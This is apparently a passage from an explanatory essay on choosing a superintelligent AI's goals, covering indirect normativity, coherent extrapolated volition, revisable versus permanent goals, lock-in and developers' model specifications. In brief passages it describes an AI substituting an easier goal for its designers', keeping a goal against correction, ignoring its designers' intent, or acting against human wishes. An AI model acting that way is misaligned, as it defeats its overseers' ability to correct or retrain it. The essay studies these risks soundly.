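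Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely, and that others are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely. They are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last, but they think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot.

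## Choosing an AI's goals: the best design or a good enough one

Dividing the galaxies and trading over them both start from people's current moral views, which may be wrong. An AI's designers could instead specify a method for working out what is worth wanting and have the AI apply it. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom prefers that designers not specify an AI's goal directly, because they would have to get so much right. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even if hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, were correct and designers chose it, they would still have to decide whether some pleasures are higher than others, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure, and how to add up pleasure in an infinite universe. If they faced ten such questions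 and had an independent 80% chance of answering each correctly, they would have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks how the Ancient Greeks could have used a superintelligent AI without dooming later generations to live by Greek values. Someone who wants to program in "liberal democratic values" today faces much the same problem, since they would probably want to adjust the definition after a little more discussion.

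### Acting on a goal the AI does not yet know

Bostrom explains the idea with a sealed envelope. The designers put a description of some values inside and tell the AI to maximize whatever the letter describes. The AI can't see the letter, but it can guess that people are more likely to have written "minimize injustice" than "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags". It weighs each action by its guesses:

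value of an action = sum over possible worlds of P(world) × [sum over value scales of P(that scale is the right one) × value of the world on that scale].

Suppose the letter contains one of the two scales on which we compared X, the future of blissful minds, with Y, the future of fewer and richer lives. X scored 0.9 on the first scale and 0.3 on the second, and Y scored 0.5 and 0.9. If the AI thinks the two scales equally likely, X has an expected score of 0.6 and Y has 0.7, so its best guess is Y. But if it reads the letter first, it can build whichever future scores 0.9. That is 0.2 better than guessing, so the AI has a strong reason to learn what the letter says and to avoid anything irreversible in the meantime.

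The AI's best guess still depends on how we convert between the scales, as it did when moral theories disagreed. Once the AI has read the letter and knows which scale is right, the conversion no longer matters. Indirect normativity reduces the problem of comparing scales but doesn't remove it, because the AI may have to act before it is certain.

Defining the goal is also a technical problem, which Bostrom describes as open. If the goal's reference to the letter is worded carelessly, the AI might replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. The AI might also understand exactly what its designers meant but have no motivation to do it.

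### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI take its goal from humanity's wishes. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to have box B, and that simply handing him box A would not help him.

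Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone at once. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict these wishes from detailed models of people's minds and act where they agree. Three things would weaken a prediction:

- Spread: the person's future wishes are unpredictable.
- Muddle: the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would be unhappy with a banana and unhappy without one.
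- Distance: the person today would struggle to understand or accept the wish.

Agreement is not a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant descendants would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake we have. (Yudkowsky was unsure how many of these rules belonged in the first version.)

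CEV needs no finished scale of value because it is only a starting procedure. It determines what people would want to replace it with, and is then replaced by that. The replacement could be a world government, an equal share of resources for everyone, or nothing, in which case the AI shuts down. A later paper, Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), presents this as a way for machines to discover our goals without anyone programming a particular moral theory into them.

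Yudkowsky rejected the idea of starting by granting each person's wishes separately, because separate individuals could not change the rules that govern how they interact, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could change the rules, and it could still decide to give each person control over their own life.

CEV assumes that the AI can predict people's idealized wishes without running simulations so detailed that they are themselves people, and that those wishes overlap enough to guide action. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept CEV because each expects that better-informed people would agree with them. At least one of them is mistaken, but they have less reason to fight over the AI.

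If people would still disagree after all that reflection, CEV is supposed to leave the matter alone. That could lose a lot of value. Almost everyone would want to avoid Prison, but people might never agree about how to use distant galaxies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could easily still disagree about such things after reflection. An AI that acted only on agreement might then protect only something like Village. Owen values Village at 0.1, so for him this would lose nine tenths of the difference in value between the best future and extinction.

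CEV could also go badly even if it worked as designed. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might care about others. The remaining 80% could allow anyone to do anything with their own computers, including creating and torturing innocent minds. Bostrom adds that if the AI acts only on broad agreement among humans, a selfish minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Including those minds in the procedure from the start would require the designers to decide who counts, one of the moral questions they hoped to leave open.

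One possible safeguard is what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no. He doubts that this would be easy, because something in a good future will probably horrify us, just as interracial marriage might have horrified someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000. He would let programmers stop a design they can't accept, but not adjust it until they like the result. He would let them stop and try again no more than about three times.

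Bostrom similarly suggests having a separate AI preview the outcome, with statistics on wellbeing and biographies of typical inhabitants, and giving a reviewer a few vetoes. A preview could catch a disastrous error, but it could also show the Taliban and the humanist which of them would lose, and restart the fight that CEV was meant to prevent.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the main problems with CEV are that it is difficult to build and that human values might not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky called CEV obsolete almost immediately. He kept the procedure for choosing a future, but thought he had confused it with a description of a pleasant one.

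### Doing what is right, or what is permissible

If humanity's idealized wishes might be cruel, it may be better not to rely on them. Bostrom's first alternative is to give the AI the goal of doing what is morally right and let it work out what that is. The designers again don't need a finished scale today, and they also avoid deciding whose wishes to include and how much agreement to require.

Telling an AI to do what is morally right assumes that there are moral truths and that the AI can find them. Bostrom would add an instruction to switch to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or shut down if there are none. The concept of rightness is a harder problem. Arbital objects that designers have to give the AI a question it can compute, and "right" is only a word. Bostrom replies that "the people we wished we were", a phrase from the definition of CEV, is no easier to put into code. An AI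 that understood human language well enough could learn both ideas.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 24*, a LessWrong discussion of these proposals, has a better objection. Philosophers usually reject a moral theory that leads to a repugnant conclusion, and their sense of what is repugnant comes partly from human evolution. An AI without that sense might have no way to begin judging moral theories. It could treat human reactions as evidence, but it would then have to decide whose reactions to trust and how to correct them, and CEV requires the same choices.

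The proposal could also kill everyone even if it succeeded. If hedonism is true and the right action is always the one with the best results, the AI should turn us into hedonium along with everything else. Bostrom accepts this as part of the idea rather than a fault in it, since an AI that does what is right may not do what we want.

His second alternative is meant to keep some of both. The AI should take the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would prefer. It should shut down if the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no moral truths, or if building such an AI was itself wrong. The designers don't need to know where the moral limits are or what people would want within them, because the AI has to find out both.

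How much this helps depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, the AI has plenty of room to follow human wishes. If only the best action is permissible, it has almost none and behaves just as it would under the first alternative. It could not even leave us the Milky Way, as Bostrom's division of the galaxies would, because a loss of one part in a hundred billion would make that action less than the best. Bostrom is inclined to prefer the division, and admits that this means not always putting morality first.

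Shutting down is a safe failure only if the world afterwards is no worse than before. If a cautious AI switched itself off because its instructions were confused, a less cautious AI from another laboratory might take its place.

### Why the first design might only need to be reliable

Bostrom thinks a mediocre choice among these proposals could improve with time, which would make choosing less daunting. He argues that designers should aim for a highly reliable AI rather than a highly optimized one, because an AI with sound foundations will notice and repair its flaws and eventually do as much good as a perfect design would have done.

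Beliefs give the clearest example of what makes foundations sound. Suppose an AI starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is infinite. Ten independent observations, each ten times as likely in an infinite universe as in a finite one, would raise the odds to 10,000 to 1 in favour, so the AI can correct its bad initial estimate. But if it starts at exactly zero, no amount of evidence will change its mind, and it could be permanently wrong about this even if it is brilliant at everything else.

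Bostrom is less hopeful about decision theory, meaning the rule the AI uses to choose actions. An AI that gives in to blackmail might realize that it would do better with a reputation for refusing. But if it realizes this only after receiving a credible threat, it is too late to avoid the damage.

Goals are even harder to correct. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which reasons well, will fix its mistakes about steel but keep its goal, because changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Self-repair helps only if the AI's goal already refers to something that could show the current version of the goal to be mistaken, such as CEV or moral truth. "Sound foundations" must therefore include a goal of roughly the right kind, and nobody yet knows how to install one.

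Bostrom gives two reasons for accepting a design that is only close to the best. One is that the universe is so large that we would have plenty even if we wasted some of it. This is a weak answer to the argument that settling for a good AI has an opportunity cost, because on a linear view, wasting half of the universe loses half of the possible value however large the universe is. The reason works for someone like Ruth, who thinks a modest future already has most of the value of the best one.

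His other reason is that several imperfect starting points might lead to the same excellent outcome. This answers the argument about opportunity cost, because a low starting value would then be only temporary. But the strength of this answer depends on how likely the improvement is.

### Comparing a permanent AI with a revisable one

Suppose one AI would fix the value of the future at 0.3 forever. A second AI would start at 0.1 but could revise its goals, with an even chance of reaching 0.8 and otherwise staying at 0.1.

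- Permanent AI: 0.3
- Revisable AI: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45

The revisable AI is better, although its starting point is only a third as good. If its chance of improving is p, it is worth 0.1 + 0.7p, which equals the permanent AI's 0.3 when p is 2/7, or about 29%. With a 20% chance of improvement it is worth 0.24, so the permanent AI is better. The table shows how this break-even chance rises with the quality of the permanent design.

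| Value of the permanent AI | Chance of improvement the revisable AI needs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

So the argument for a good enough first design does not always favour a revisable one. A laboratory that knew its permanent design was worth 0.6 would need to be quite confident in the revisable design before preferring it. But people who fix a goal for ever usually believe it is a good one, and the Ancient Greeks would probably have scored their own values highly, so the figure for the permanent AI deserves more suspicion than the others.

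Revision could also make things worse. Suppose the revisable AI still has a 50% chance of reaching a future worth 0.8, but also has a chance q of drifting into Prison, which is worth −1, and otherwise stays at 0.1. The revisable AI is then worth 0.45 − 1.1q, so the permanent AI is better if q is above about 14%.

People who disagree about how good the starting point is will also disagree about how serious this danger is. Suppose both AIs begin by creating Village, and revision can lead only to Expansion, worth 1, or to Prison, worth −1. Ruth values Village at 0.8, so revision could gain 0.2 or lose 1.8. She should want permanent goals unless Expansion is more than nine times as likely as Prison. Owen values Village at 0.1, so revision could gain 0.9 or lose 1.1. He should want permanent goals unless Expansion is more than about 1.2 times as likely as Prison.

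The speed of improvement matters much less, at least to someone who cares about the whole future. If delay loses value at the rate Bostrom calculated, taking a million years to get the goals right would lose about a thousandth of the possible value. But the AI has to protect people while it waits and remain able to change.

### Which early choices would last

Many people expect the effects of what we do now, including any choice of an AI's goals, to "wash out", with extinction as the one exception. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that the effects of extinction could wash out too. If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and if none did, aliens might eventually settle our part of the universe. MacAskill puts each chance at around a half or more. If such successors would be as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth only about a quarter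 of what people usually suppose.

The same reasoning applies to misaligned AI, which would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who says that its future would be worse than ours is already predicting how an event this century will affect the quality of the far future. It would be odd for them to insist that nobody can make such predictions about two different human societies or two aligned AIs.

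Critics can still object that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles. This shows only that change can stop, so he also needs reasons to expect that it will. Besides enforcement by AI, he mentions rulers who never die, technology so advanced that no further invention can upset the existing order, and people who edit their own minds. A zealot might make themselves unable to doubt their religion. If many people did this before an AI extrapolated their wishes, the AI would have much less to extrapolate from.

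Space settlement could make other choices permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them first can keep them indefinitely. If an AI with revisable goals let people claim galaxies on a first-come basis, later versions of it might be unable to redistribute them, which would defeat the purpose of making its goals revisable. Designers who want to keep their options open would need to delay dividing up space as well as keep the AI's goals revisable.

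MacAskill also thinks that a short period of control could grow into a permanent one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. Longer periods alone would not make control permanent; the risk of losing power in each period would also have to fall fast enough. MacAskill gives no figures for this risk, but if it stayed at 10% per period, the chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, would be 35%, and it would keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the chance of lasting forever would be about 81%.

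If supposedly permanent goals would not last anyway, choosing the permanent AI is a smaller commitment than it appears. But if even temporary arrangements tend to become permanent, the revisable AI may have only a short time to improve. A laboratory that chose the revisable AI for its even chance of reaching 0.8 would have to ask what could prevent the revision.

### What developers choose now

No developer knows how to build any of these three designs. Developers today write down the character they want their models to have and try to train the models to match. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. If a company kept improving such a model until it became superintelligent, without deciding what a superintelligence should want, the result would be a Default AI whose goals began as a description of an assistant.

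A document describing an AI's character has the same problem as the letter in Bostrom's envelope. A model could describe the document accurately and still not be motivated by it in the way its writers intended. A company can rewrite the document and train the next model differently, but the goals remain revisable only as long as people can retrain or replace the AI.
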